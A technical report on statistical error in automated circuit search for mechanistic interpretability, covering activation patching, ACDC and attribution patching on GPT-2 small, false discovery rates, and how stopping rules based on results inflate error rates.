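# Stopping rules and false discoveries in automated circuit search

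## What does an automated circuit search do, and when is its result false?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour, whereas ordinary testing examines only inputs and outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and note a growing demand for its claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. One common claim is that a subset of a network's internal connections, called a *circuit*, carries out a particular behaviour.

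Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the usual routine. The researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a number that measures it, then decides how finely to divide the network. The researcher then intervenes on the network many times to remove every connection the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues automated this last and most tedious step with an algorithm, ACDC, which in one case kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Automation has since gone further. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent instructed to design its own experiments, run them and use the results to confirm or falsify its causal claims.

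An automated circuit search keeps a connection when the measured effect of interfering with it looks large enough. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will have effects that look large enough by chance. How often that happens depends on what the search measures and what the researcher then claims.

### The network as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers. Two kinds of component update these vectors in each layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

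Because the outputs add up, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. We can therefore treat each component as having a separate connection, or *edge*, to every later one, even though the code doesn't define these connections individually. The components and edges form the model's *computational graph*. A circuit is a subgraph that links the input to the output.

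Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, plus an input node and an output node. Each head has three inputs from the residual stream. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. Every earlier component therefore has three edges into each head, but only one into each MLP layer and one into the output. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. Most searches test edges, but some studies test whole heads.

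### One patching experiment

The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". This task, *indirect object identification*, became the field's standard example after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Recent work such as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) still uses almost the same sentence.

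A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. The usual measure of the model's performance in this experiment is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". At zero the two names are equally probable, and a difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated prompts, which corresponds to a factor of about 35. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

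The search also needs a *corrupted* prompt, which resembles the original (*clean*) prompt but lacks whatever makes "Mary" the right answer. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, for example "When Mary and John went for a walk, Anna gave an apple to". "Mary" and "John" now appear once each, so the model gives them roughly equal probability and the logit difference falls to around zero.

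*Activation patching* replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another. Consider the edge from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) into the query of head 9.9. According to Wang and colleagues, head 9.9 copies a name to the output, and head 8.6 steers it away from the name that occurred twice. To test the edge, researchers first run the corrupted prompt and save 8.6's output. They then run the clean prompt, but when 9.9 forms its query, they subtract 8.6's clean output from the query's input and add the saved output. Every other component still reads 8.6's clean output, and everything after 9.9 computes as usual from 9.9's new output.

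Suppose the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 3.1. The *patching effect* of this edge on this pair of prompts is then 0.4. Some researchers divide the effect by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 stands for the whole behaviour. If the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of zero, the gap is 3.5, and an effect of 0.4 becomes about 0.11.

The experiment can also run in reverse. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the corrupted prompt, restore one clean value and measure how much this recovers the right answer. The two directions can give very different results. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tried both on whole heads with 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting head 9.9 in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 on average,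 while restoring it in a corrupted run raised the difference by 2.58. The rest of the model is in a different state in each case, and the head's marginal contribution is smaller on clean inputs. From here on, "patching effect" means the clean-run version, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe as the current default.

### From one pair of prompts to "the task"

Write m(x) for the logit difference on a clean prompt x, and m_e(x, x′) for the logit difference when edge e carries its value from the corrupted prompt x′. The effect on that pair is

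D_e(x, x′) = m(x) − m_e(x, x′),

and the average effect over the whole population of prompt pairs is

μ_e = E[D_e(x, x′)].

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) define the same average with the opposite sign and argue that circuit searches are implicit attempts to estimate it.

For a given model, prompt pair and patch, D_e is the same every time, apart from rounding in the hardware. The randomness comes from which prompts are sampled. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) builds its indirect-object prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. If every template took two different names, one object and one place, there would be about 93 billion possible clean prompts. Each split of the benchmark holds 10,000, and another draw would contain different sentences and give a somewhat different average.

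The size of the difference depends on how much the effect varies between pairs. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 small and found standard deviations often close to half the mean. This variation matters little for a strong edge. The standard error of an average over 100 pairs is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the average for such an edge is about 20 standard errors from zero. The problem is the thousands of edges whose true average is near zero, because their sample averages scatter around zero.

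Two similar claims about an edge can differ in whether they are subject to sampling error. "On these 1,000 pairs, patching this edge lowered the logit difference by 0.06 on average" has none, because it reports a calculation that anyone can check. "This edge matters for indirect object identification" is a claim about μ_e, so a researcher who has seen only a sample can be wrong about it. Published claims about circuits are nearly always of the second kind, because a fact about 1,000 particular sentences is of little interest.

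Even μ_e refers only to the population of prompts that the generator defines. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. No test on prompts from the original templates could have revealed this. μ_e also depends on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names with adding random noise to the model's representation of the name, and the two methods identified different sets of heads as important. Changing the corruption therefore changes the quantity being tested, so earlier results may not hold.

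Exact patching is slow because the computation it needs grows with the number of prompts times the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 32 million runs. Most large searches therefore use *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching each edge. It multiplies the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient of the output measure, which is the rate at which that measure responds to small changes at the receiving component. A later version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, because the gradient at the clean input alone can be near zero even where the full patch has a large effect.

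These methods need only a few passes per prompt pair for all edges together, but they estimate something slightly different from μ_e. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the edge version and compared it with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27), even though the fast method did well overall at recovering circuits that humans had already described. Using more prompts would make the estimate of the average attribution score more precise, but would not bring that average closer to μ_e.

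### What can be false about a circuit

A published circuit usually comes with several claims. One is that each edge in it matters, meaning that μ_e exceeds some meaningful size. Another is that the circuit *suffices*, meaning that the behaviour survives when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Researchers measure this as *faithfulness*. Hanna and colleagues compute it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit's performance matches the full model's on clean prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, although they removed the other heads by substituting average values instead of patching.

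Neither of these claims implies the other. The entire network suffices, but it contains thousands of edges that the behaviour doesn't need. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. Patching any single edge has no effect because the other circuit still produces the answer, so no edge matters when tested by itself, even though each circuit suffices. Real models contain milder cases. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting head 10.2 alone lowered the logit difference by just 0.05, but by 0.31 once they had also disabled the main heads that copy names.

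The proposed mechanism for the indirect-object circuit has three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. This description could be wrong even if every edge in the circuit matters and the circuit suffices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and list checks they left out for lack of time, including whether the heads that supposedly detect repeated names really compare tokens in the way the description requires. Measuring faithfulness cannot show whether the description is right. A smaller circuit, without the heads that act as backups or push against the right answer, came about as close to the full model's performance as the 26-head one did.

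The rest of this report focuses on claims about edges and sufficiency. Both are claims about an average over prompts, and statistics can bound how often a researcher is wrong about an average. A claim about a mechanism also needs other kinds of evidence, but errors in the circuit still affect it, because an explanation of what an edge does is false if the edge does nothing.

### Error rates, for one edge and for many

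A statistical test starts with a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test may reject. For an edge, this is usually that μ_e is no larger than a tolerance δ, the largest effect considered too small to matter. Other null hypotheses lead to different conclusions. Setting δ to zero would be unwise because few effects are exactly zero in a network where each component feeds all the later ones, and with enough prompts a test would flag nearly every edge with a positive effect, however small.

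The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) equivalently defines it as the smallest error level at which the test would still reject. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.02, and 100 prompt pairs give an average effect of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.02, so the average is two standard errors above the tolerance. If the edge's true effect were exactly 0.02, an average of at least 0.06 would occur about 2.3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.023. A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 will wrongly reject a true null hypothesis no more than about 5% of the time, provided they chose to use 100 pairs before seeing any results.

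That guarantee applies to a single test. A *false discovery* is an edge that the search reports although its null hypothesis is true, and more tests tend to produce more of them. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) gives an example with 80 biological neurons, which have 6,320 possible directed connections. Testing each connection at the 0.05 level would produce about 316 false discoveries if none of the connections were real. The same calculation for GPT-2 small gives about 1,625. That number is worryingly large next to the 68 edges that ACDC reports, although the two are not directly comparable because ACDC does not compute p-values.

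An invented example helps to distinguish the error rates. Suppose a search tests 1,000 edges at the 0.05 level, 40 of those edges really matter, and the average counts are as follows.

| | Search reports it | Search leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge matters (μ_e > δ) | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Edge does not matter (μ_e ≤ δ) | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

*Power* is the probability of detecting a real effect, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. The error rate per test is 48 out of 960, the 5% that the researcher chose, but 48 of the 80 reported edges are false. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among everything reported, counted as zero when the search reports nothing. In this example it is about 60%. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests, here practically 100%.

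A stricter threshold reduces false discoveries but misses more real effects. If the researcher requires a p-value below 0.001 and all 40 real effects are equally strong, a normal approximation gives about one false discovery and 11 true ones. The FDR falls to around 8%, and power falls from 80% to 27%. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false discovery among the 960 edges with no real effect, is still about 62% if the tests are independent.

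Which rate to control depends on what the circuit is for. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods from the neighbouring field of inferring causal graphs from data, calls the FDR the natural target for exploratory work. Someone whose safety argument depends on every edge in a circuit might reasonably insist on the family-wise rate. According to the survey, users of PC, a standard algorithm in that field, adjust the significance level to trade false edges against missing ones, so the level they set does not bound the error rate of the finished graph. The cut-off in a circuit search is usually used the same way. Some circuit research does apply FDR corrections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, applies one at the 5% level to all its hypothesis tests, but those tests compare properties of circuits, such as their completeness,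 and are not used to select edges.

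## At which points do the results decide when a search stops?

The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues is still used as a search method and as a baseline for newer ones. It is short enough to go through in full, so we can use it to see which decisions in a search depend on the data.

### ACDC, line by line

ACDC judges a candidate circuit H by how closely its predictions match those of the full model G. To run H on a prompt pair, it feeds in the clean prompt but makes every edge outside H carry its corrupted value. It then compares the two sets of next-token probabilities using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

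KL = Σ_y G(y) · log( G(y) / H(y) ),

where y runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows when H gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under G. Let D(H) be the average over all prompt pairs. Conmy and colleagues preferred this measure to the logit difference partly because a circuit cannot overshoot it. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, but no circuit can do better than a divergence of zero.

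The researcher supplies the graph, the prompt pairs and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Let H be the full graph.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next component, and go through the edges that enter it one at a time.
4. Cut the edge temporarily and compute D again, with all previously removed edges still cut.
5. If D has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
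6. When no edges are left to visit, return H.

Suppose there is one prompt and only two possible next tokens, and the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 90%. Let τ be 0.0575, the value used for the main indirect-object circuit in Conmy and colleagues' paper. Cutting a first edge lowers the probability to 80% and raises D from 0 to 0.037. This increase is less than τ, so ACDC removes the edge. Cutting a second edge as well would lower the probability to 70% and raise D from 0.037 to 0.116. This increase is more than τ, so ACDC keeps the second edge.

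The best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. The run on 100 such prompts kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had traced by hand. That was strong evidence in 2023 that a program could do this part of the work. But Conmy and colleagues' own edge-level version of the hand-traced circuit has 262 edges, so the run recovered only about a quarter of it.

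The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise D, but it does not cap the circuit's total divergence, and it is not an error rate. D starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of all the changes ACDC accepted, and tens of thousands of small rises can add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a search on the language model Pythia-410m used a τ of about 0.00025 and removed roughly 96% of 80,581 edges. The resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.29 on validation prompts, more than a thousand times τ.

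Descriptions of the rule also vary. Barez and colleagues write that ACDC removes an edge if the *absolute* change is below τ. Under that version, an edge that makes the match much worse would stay, because removing it causes a large change. The original rule removes any edge whose removal improves the match.

### The prompts are fixed but the path is not

*Optional stopping* means letting the results so far decide when to stop, while analysing them as if the sample size had been fixed. A single run of ACDC does not do this, at least in the strict sense, although the algorithm reacts to each result. The researcher chooses the prompts in advance (Conmy and colleagues used 50 for indirect objects, all from one template). The algorithm then visits the edges in a set order and stops at the end of the list, so no result can prolong the run.

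An implementation may skip components that have already lost every route to the output, which makes the number of tests depend on the results. This is harmless because the full algorithm would have removed the edges into those components anyway, since cutting them doesn't change the output.

ACDC tests each edge in the circuit left by its earlier removals, so later decisions depend on earlier ones, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. The null hypothesis for an edge is therefore about its effect in a partly pruned graph, not μ_e, its average effect in the full model. The prompts used to test the edge also determined that graph. With another sample of prompts, one early borderline decision could go the other way, and many later tests would then be run on a different graph. A p-value that treated the pruned graph as fixed would ignore this dependence on the prompts.

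The order in which ACDC visits edges also affects the result. In the example with "Mary", suppose that cutting either edge alone lowers the probability to 80%. ACDC then removes whichever edge it visits first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues built an extreme case, a toy model in which either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC pruned the first head it visited and kept the second. This is a false removal if the aim is to find everything that can produce the behaviour. But testing each head separately in the full model would have been worse, because the search would have dropped both, as with Wang and colleagues' two parallel circuits.

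Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so no order for searching them is inherently right. By default, Conmy and colleagues went from higher-numbered heads to lower ones, but for one task, continuing a repeated sequence, they reversed the order because it gave better results.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured how much the order of heads within each layer matters by varying it and running ACDC on the indirect-object task, with τ fixed at 0.00398. The circuits had 353 edges on average, with only 174 in every circuit and 608 in at least one. When they set cut edges to zero instead of to their corrupted values, the average circuit had 2,195 edges, with 302 in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one. Using more prompts would not remove this dependence on order, since the order would still decide between edges that can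 replace each other.

Some searches also let the results decide which tests to run. The automatic path patching in *APP* (2025) finds the heads that affect a given receiver, then searches for the heads that affect those. It sets its inclusion threshold from the spread of the effects it has observed, and if no head meets the criteria, it adds none for that receiver. If the search wrongly rejects a head, it never tests what feeds into that head and so loses the whole branch, which biases it towards false removal.

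### Where the results do end the search

Between runs, a researcher or a script uses the results to decide whether to stop the search or continue it by collecting more prompts, trying another circuit size or starting again.

| Decision | What the researcher watches | What ends the search | Error it favours | Reporting of abandoned attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add more prompts | One edge's average effect and its uncertainty | The edge looks clearly important, or clearly unimportant | False inclusion in the first case, false removal in the second | Hard to detect, because papers give the final number of prompts |
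| Add edges or change τ | Faithfulness and circuit size | Faithfulness reaches a target | False removal if luck lifts the score, false inclusion if the target is very high | Mixed: some papers show every size, others only the chosen one |
| Repeat with new prompts, settings or granularity | The whole circuit and its interpretation | The researcher is satisfied | Mostly false inclusion, since attempts that find nothing tend to disappear | Occasional remarks, often without numbers |

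### Adding prompts until an edge looks clear

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, and 100 prompt pairs give an edge an average effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. The p-value is about 0.07, which is suggestive but above 0.05. The researcher adds 50 pairs, tests again, and continues until the p-value falls below 0.05. This gives an edge that doesn't matter several chances to pass the test, and it needs to pass only once because the researcher stops collecting data after a success. The error rate therefore rises, by an amount calculated in the next section.

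A researcher who wants a small circuit may instead add prompts until the edge looks negligible, which makes wrongly removing it more likely. Stopping as soon as the edge looks either important or negligible can lead to wrongly keeping or wrongly removing it, and the proportion of each error depends on where the two boundaries are set.

No published circuit search seems to openly follow any of these rules. Researchers usually fix the number of prompts, and when they do add some, the reason can be unrelated to the results. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how language models close parentheses in code. They discarded prompts that the model got wrong, then sampled more so that their circuit search had as many prompts as the method they were comparing it with. They did not base that decision on the measured effects of individual heads.

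Researchers who report using 1,000 prompts seldom make clear whether they planned on that number from the start. They also have a good reason to keep the number flexible. Exact patching is slow, and most edges are probably easy to classify, so it makes sense to run extra prompts only for the doubtful ones. In *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours on a data-centre GPU to find a circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while edge attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

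### Adding edges until the circuit is faithful

That difference in speed has changed how searches end. With attribution patching, a researcher scores every edge once, ranks them and keeps the top k. The ranking doesn't determine k, so researchers usually choose it by looking at faithfulness.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used an explicit stopping rule of this kind. They studied how four language models detect errors in simple arithmetic, using prompts from eight templates. For each template, they scored the edges on 5,000 prompt pairs, then used another 1,000 pairs to choose how many to keep. They started with the top 100 edges and added 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. The resulting circuits had between 100 and 900 edges, so they may have checked faithfulness up to 41 times for a single circuit.

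Holding back the 1,000 pairs was sensible because some edges rank highly due to chance features of the prompts used to score them, and new prompts don't share those features. But once the held-back pairs have been used to choose k, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of the circuit's faithfulness. Getting an unbiased estimate would require a third set.

The bias comes from stopping at the first success. The measured faithfulness at each size is the true value plus sampling error, so the search tends to stop where the error is favourable. The resulting circuit is slightly too small, and its faithfulness is slightly overstated. The error should be modest with 1,000 pairs, though the problem would be worse with 50 prompts. The bias should also be limited because the 41 checks are far from independent, since neighbouring circuits share most of their edges and all of their prompts.

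A circuit can also score near 100% because its errors cancel. Some edges push against the right answer, so a circuit without them can outperform the full model until it also loses some helpful edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC with logit difference as the metric, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the target was about 3.55. A rule that stopped the first time the value came close to the target could have stopped at a circuit whose errors in opposite directions cancelled.

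High targets create a different problem. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows it by reporting results at several targets for two versions of GPT-2 small. One version received ordinary further training, and the other was trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The figures are the smallest circuit sizes, on a coarse grid, that reached each level of faithfulness on the indirect-object task.

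| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who stopped at 70% would conclude that the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, and one who stopped at 95% would conclude that its circuit is eight times larger. (Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit.) The step from 90% to 95% also shows how false inclusions arise. It took the ordinary model 12,000 more edges, with an average net gain of less than a thousandth of a percentage point per edge. The larger circuit may well suffice, but hardly anyone would say that each of those edges matters.

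Targets differ widely between papers. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models process gender, looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of performance. It tried 10,000 edges, then 20,000, 30,000 and so on, and plotted faithfulness at each size. Readers can see from such a plot what circuit size a different target would have given.

Rai and colleagues required a score of 90%, measured on their test prompts. They reported circuit sizes only where the score was high, and these ranged from a single attention head to 8,179, counting a head separately at each token position. Of the 22 scores they list, eight are 0.90 or 0.91, as one would expect if the search often stopped soon after reaching 90%. The circuits were only a baseline, so the study depended little on them. But Rai and colleagues chose which circuits to report partly by their scores on the test prompts, so those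 prompts can't confirm the scores.

The algorithm in *LAWFUL* (2026) adds whichever component helps most until the circuit reaches a target, and does this for targets from 0.3 to 0.9. At each target, it then tries to delete components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. This step favours false removal, because if a useful component looks dispensable by chance in one of the orders, its circuit is likely to be the one kept. But the number of attempts is public, so a reader could in principle allow for this.

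With ACDC, the equivalent of choosing k is to try several values of τ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 values between 0.000001 and 0.01. For each model, it picked one of the values for which no alternative gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. The study tested whether circuits differ between common and rare words, so it chose τ on a separate control set with a natural mix of words and then used that value in every condition. This prevents the choice of τ from favouring one condition over another. The choice still matters, because moving to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three.

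The MIB benchmark avoids a target altogether by scoring a method on its whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one of its two measures, the area between that curve and the ideal value of 1. The method doesn't have to pick a single size, so there is no search to stop early. This works well for comparing methods, but a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour still has to choose one circuit.

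### Repeating the search until the result is satisfying

Conmy and colleagues describe researchers repeating the whole routine, from choosing prompts to patching. The researchers change the prompts or divide the network more finely or coarsely each time, "until they are satisfied" with their account of what the circuit's parts do. Similarly, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when a test contradicts a hypothesis about what the components do, researchers must improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided up the network.

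Exploratory science normally works this way, and finding a good circuit requires some trial and error. But "satisfied" has no definition. A researcher may stop because the circuit is small and faithful, because it resembles an earlier one, or because it tells a clear story. Each new attempt gives a false circuit another chance to meet one of these standards, and the number of attempts can grow quickly when a language-model agent runs the loop.

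*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) is unusually open about such decisions. The researchers looked for circuits in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, patching with either average values or values from other inputs. For addition and multiplication, patching with averages gave circuits of length zero, and they excluded those results. For powers and exponentials, they used only averages, partly because computing time was limited and partly because they had already found correct circuits.

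Excluding empty results changes what an error rate means, though there may be good technical reasons to distrust a circuit with nothing in it. An empty result counts as zero false discoveries in the false discovery rate, so removing empty results raises the average share of false discoveries among the remaining results. If a researcher stops after finding a correct circuit, nobody learns whether the second method would have disagreed.

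The Greater-Than result shows why it helps to see the other attempts. For the 68-edge circuit, Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a task-specific measure, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and set τ to 0.01585. They also tested both measures over a range of thresholds and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-traced circuit from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. The KL divergence scored 0.853 and the task-specific measure only 0.461. Because the paper includes this full comparison, readers can see that the famous circuit is a good result from a combination of task and measure that did poorly overall.

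Other papers disclose less. Rai and colleagues first tried faster approximate methods, including edge attribution patching, and report that these did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, but they give no scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the original ACDC code failed on the models it studied, and gives figures for a rejected attribution method, which recovered 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC at the same circuit sizes. Readers can learn from a remark without figures that there were other attempts, but to correct for them they would also need to know how many there were.

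## How much does stopping on the results raise the error rate?

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and an edge's true average effect is also exactly 0.02. The edge does not matter, but only just, so of all the unimportant edges it is the most likely to pass a test. Let its effect vary between prompt pairs with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. After n pairs, the researcher computes

Z_n = (average effect over n pairs − δ) / (σ/√n),

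which is the number of standard errors by which the sample average exceeds the tolerance. For any n chosen in advance, Z_n roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore passes the edge when Z_n is above 1.645.

With 100 pairs the standard error is 0.02, so the edge passes if its average effect is above 0.053. Suppose the edge fails, and the researcher adds 100 pairs and tests all 200 together. The standard error falls to 0.014, and the edge now passes if its average effect is above 0.043. Each test alone has a 5% error rate. The results are correlated because the second test reuses the data from the first (the correlation between Z_m and Z_n is √(m/n), here 0.71). The chance that the edge passes at least one of the tests is 8.0%.

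The risk is much higher when the first result narrowly misses significance. The edge in the previous section's example had a p-value of about 0.07 after 100 pairs. If its true effect is only 0.02, there is a 23% chance that 50 more pairs will bring the p-value below 0.05.

### More looks at the same edge

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how the error rate grows when a researcher repeatedly tests accumulating data at an unadjusted 5% level. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced looks, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* tabulates the figures for 10 to 100 looks. The last column below shows the rate when the researcher instead discards the old prompts and starts again with new ones.

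| Number of tests | Prompts accumulate | Fresh prompts for every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |

The figures for accumulating data apply to a two-sided test, which rejects when Z_n is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A one-sided test at the same level has a slightly lower error rate (8.0% instead of 8.3% after two looks). Later results are consistent with the table. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and got false positives 37.6% of the time. In the same simulation, an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a later section applies to edges, gave 2.2%. McPherson returned to the problem in 1974, and the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential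 analysis* describes one of his scenarios, in which ten looks raised the error rate to nearly 20% and bringing it back to 5% required a threshold of 1.07% at each look.

A search could realistically take a hundred looks at the data. One split of the MIB benchmark holds 10,000 indirect-object prompts, so a script that tested an edge after every 100 prompts would reach that number.

The inflation is smaller if each prompt gives only a yes or a no, for example whether patching the edge changes the model's answer. *Interim analyses* also lists error rates for this kind of data when it is tested after every observation: 5.5% after 10 looks and 23% after 100. One reason is that no test can reach significance before the sixth observation, since even five identical results have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 when the two outcomes are equally likely.

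### Why the rate tends to 100%

The *law of the iterated logarithm* describes how far a sum of random deviations strays from zero in the long run. Applied to an edge exactly at the tolerance, it states that Z_n keeps returning to the neighbourhood of

√(2 log log n)

however long the researcher continues, and that it exceeds this curve by any fixed percentage only finitely often. The curve has no upper limit. Any fixed cut-off, whether 1.645 or 5, therefore lies below it eventually, and Z_n is certain to cross the cut-off at some point.

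The correlation √(m/n), which depends only on the ratio of the two sample sizes, helps to explain why. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, its result has a correlation of just 0.1 with the original, so the researcher has almost a new chance of a false pass. An unlimited search can grow a hundredfold again and again, but each increase takes a hundred times as much data as the one before, so the error rate climbs slowly. The curve is at 2.0 for a thousand prompt pairs, 2.3 for a million and 2.5 for a billion.

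Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define the stopping time τ (not ACDC's threshold) as the first n at which the p-value P_n is at most α. For every fixed n, the probability that P_n ≤ α is at most α. At n = τ, it is typically 1, because the search stops only when the test has succeeded. Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, recalls that the statistician I. J. Good liked to compare a researcher who stops this way to a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

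The certainty applies only to an edge whose true effect is exactly at the tolerance. If the true effect is 0.01, the average drifts away from the cut-off as data accumulate, and after 1,600 pairs it is expected to be two standard errors from the tolerance. Such an edge can still pass by luck, most likely at an early look, but it may well never pass.

### Starting again with fresh prompts

If a researcher draws new prompts for each attempt and stops at the first success, the attempts are independent. The chance that all k fail is 0.95^k, so the error rate is 1 − 0.95^k, or 40% for ten attempts. This is about twice the rate for ten looks at accumulating data. When prompts accumulate, early results that failed the test stay in the average and make a later success less likely, whereas a researcher who starts again discards them. Pooling all ten samples and testing once would return the rate to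 5%.

Fresh prompts can also make a search stricter. If the search requires every edge to pass on two independent samples, an edge at the tolerance gets through only 0.25% of the time. The error rate rises when the search instead accepts an edge after one success out of many attempts.

Adding prompts to test a doubtful edge is accumulating data. Rerunning a whole search on new prompts until the circuit looks right is closer to starting afresh, and a language-model agent could easily make ten such attempts. Many reruns keep the same prompts and change τ, the order of the heads or the output measure. Those attempts share much of the same chance variation, so the error rate for ten of them would normally be between 5% and 40%, depending on how similar they are.

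Growing a circuit until it is faithful fits neither calculation well. Bertolazzi and colleagues' rule allowed up to 41 checks, all on the same 1,000 prompt pairs and largely the same edges, so it resembles repeated looks more than fresh attempts. The percentages in the table still do not carry over, because a faithfulness target is not a 5% test. A single run of ACDC tests a great many edges, but it tests each one only once on a fixed set of prompts, so it involves no repeated looks.

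### Thousands of edges

If every edge in GPT-2 small is exactly at the tolerance, testing each edge once produces about 1,600 false discoveries on average, as calculated earlier. With ten looks per edge, the expected number rises to about 6,300, using the two-sided rate. With ten fresh attempts, keeping every edge that passed at least once, it is about 13,000. Measuring all edges on the same prompts doesn't change these averages, because expected counts add up whether or not the errors are related. But an unusual sample of prompts can make many edges pass together, so one search may produce far more false discoveries than the average and another far fewer.

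Extra looks also help the search find real edges, so a fair comparison has to count the real edges it finds as well as the false ones. The invented search in the first section tested 1,000 edges, of which 40 mattered. We can assume that the other 960 were exactly at the tolerance.

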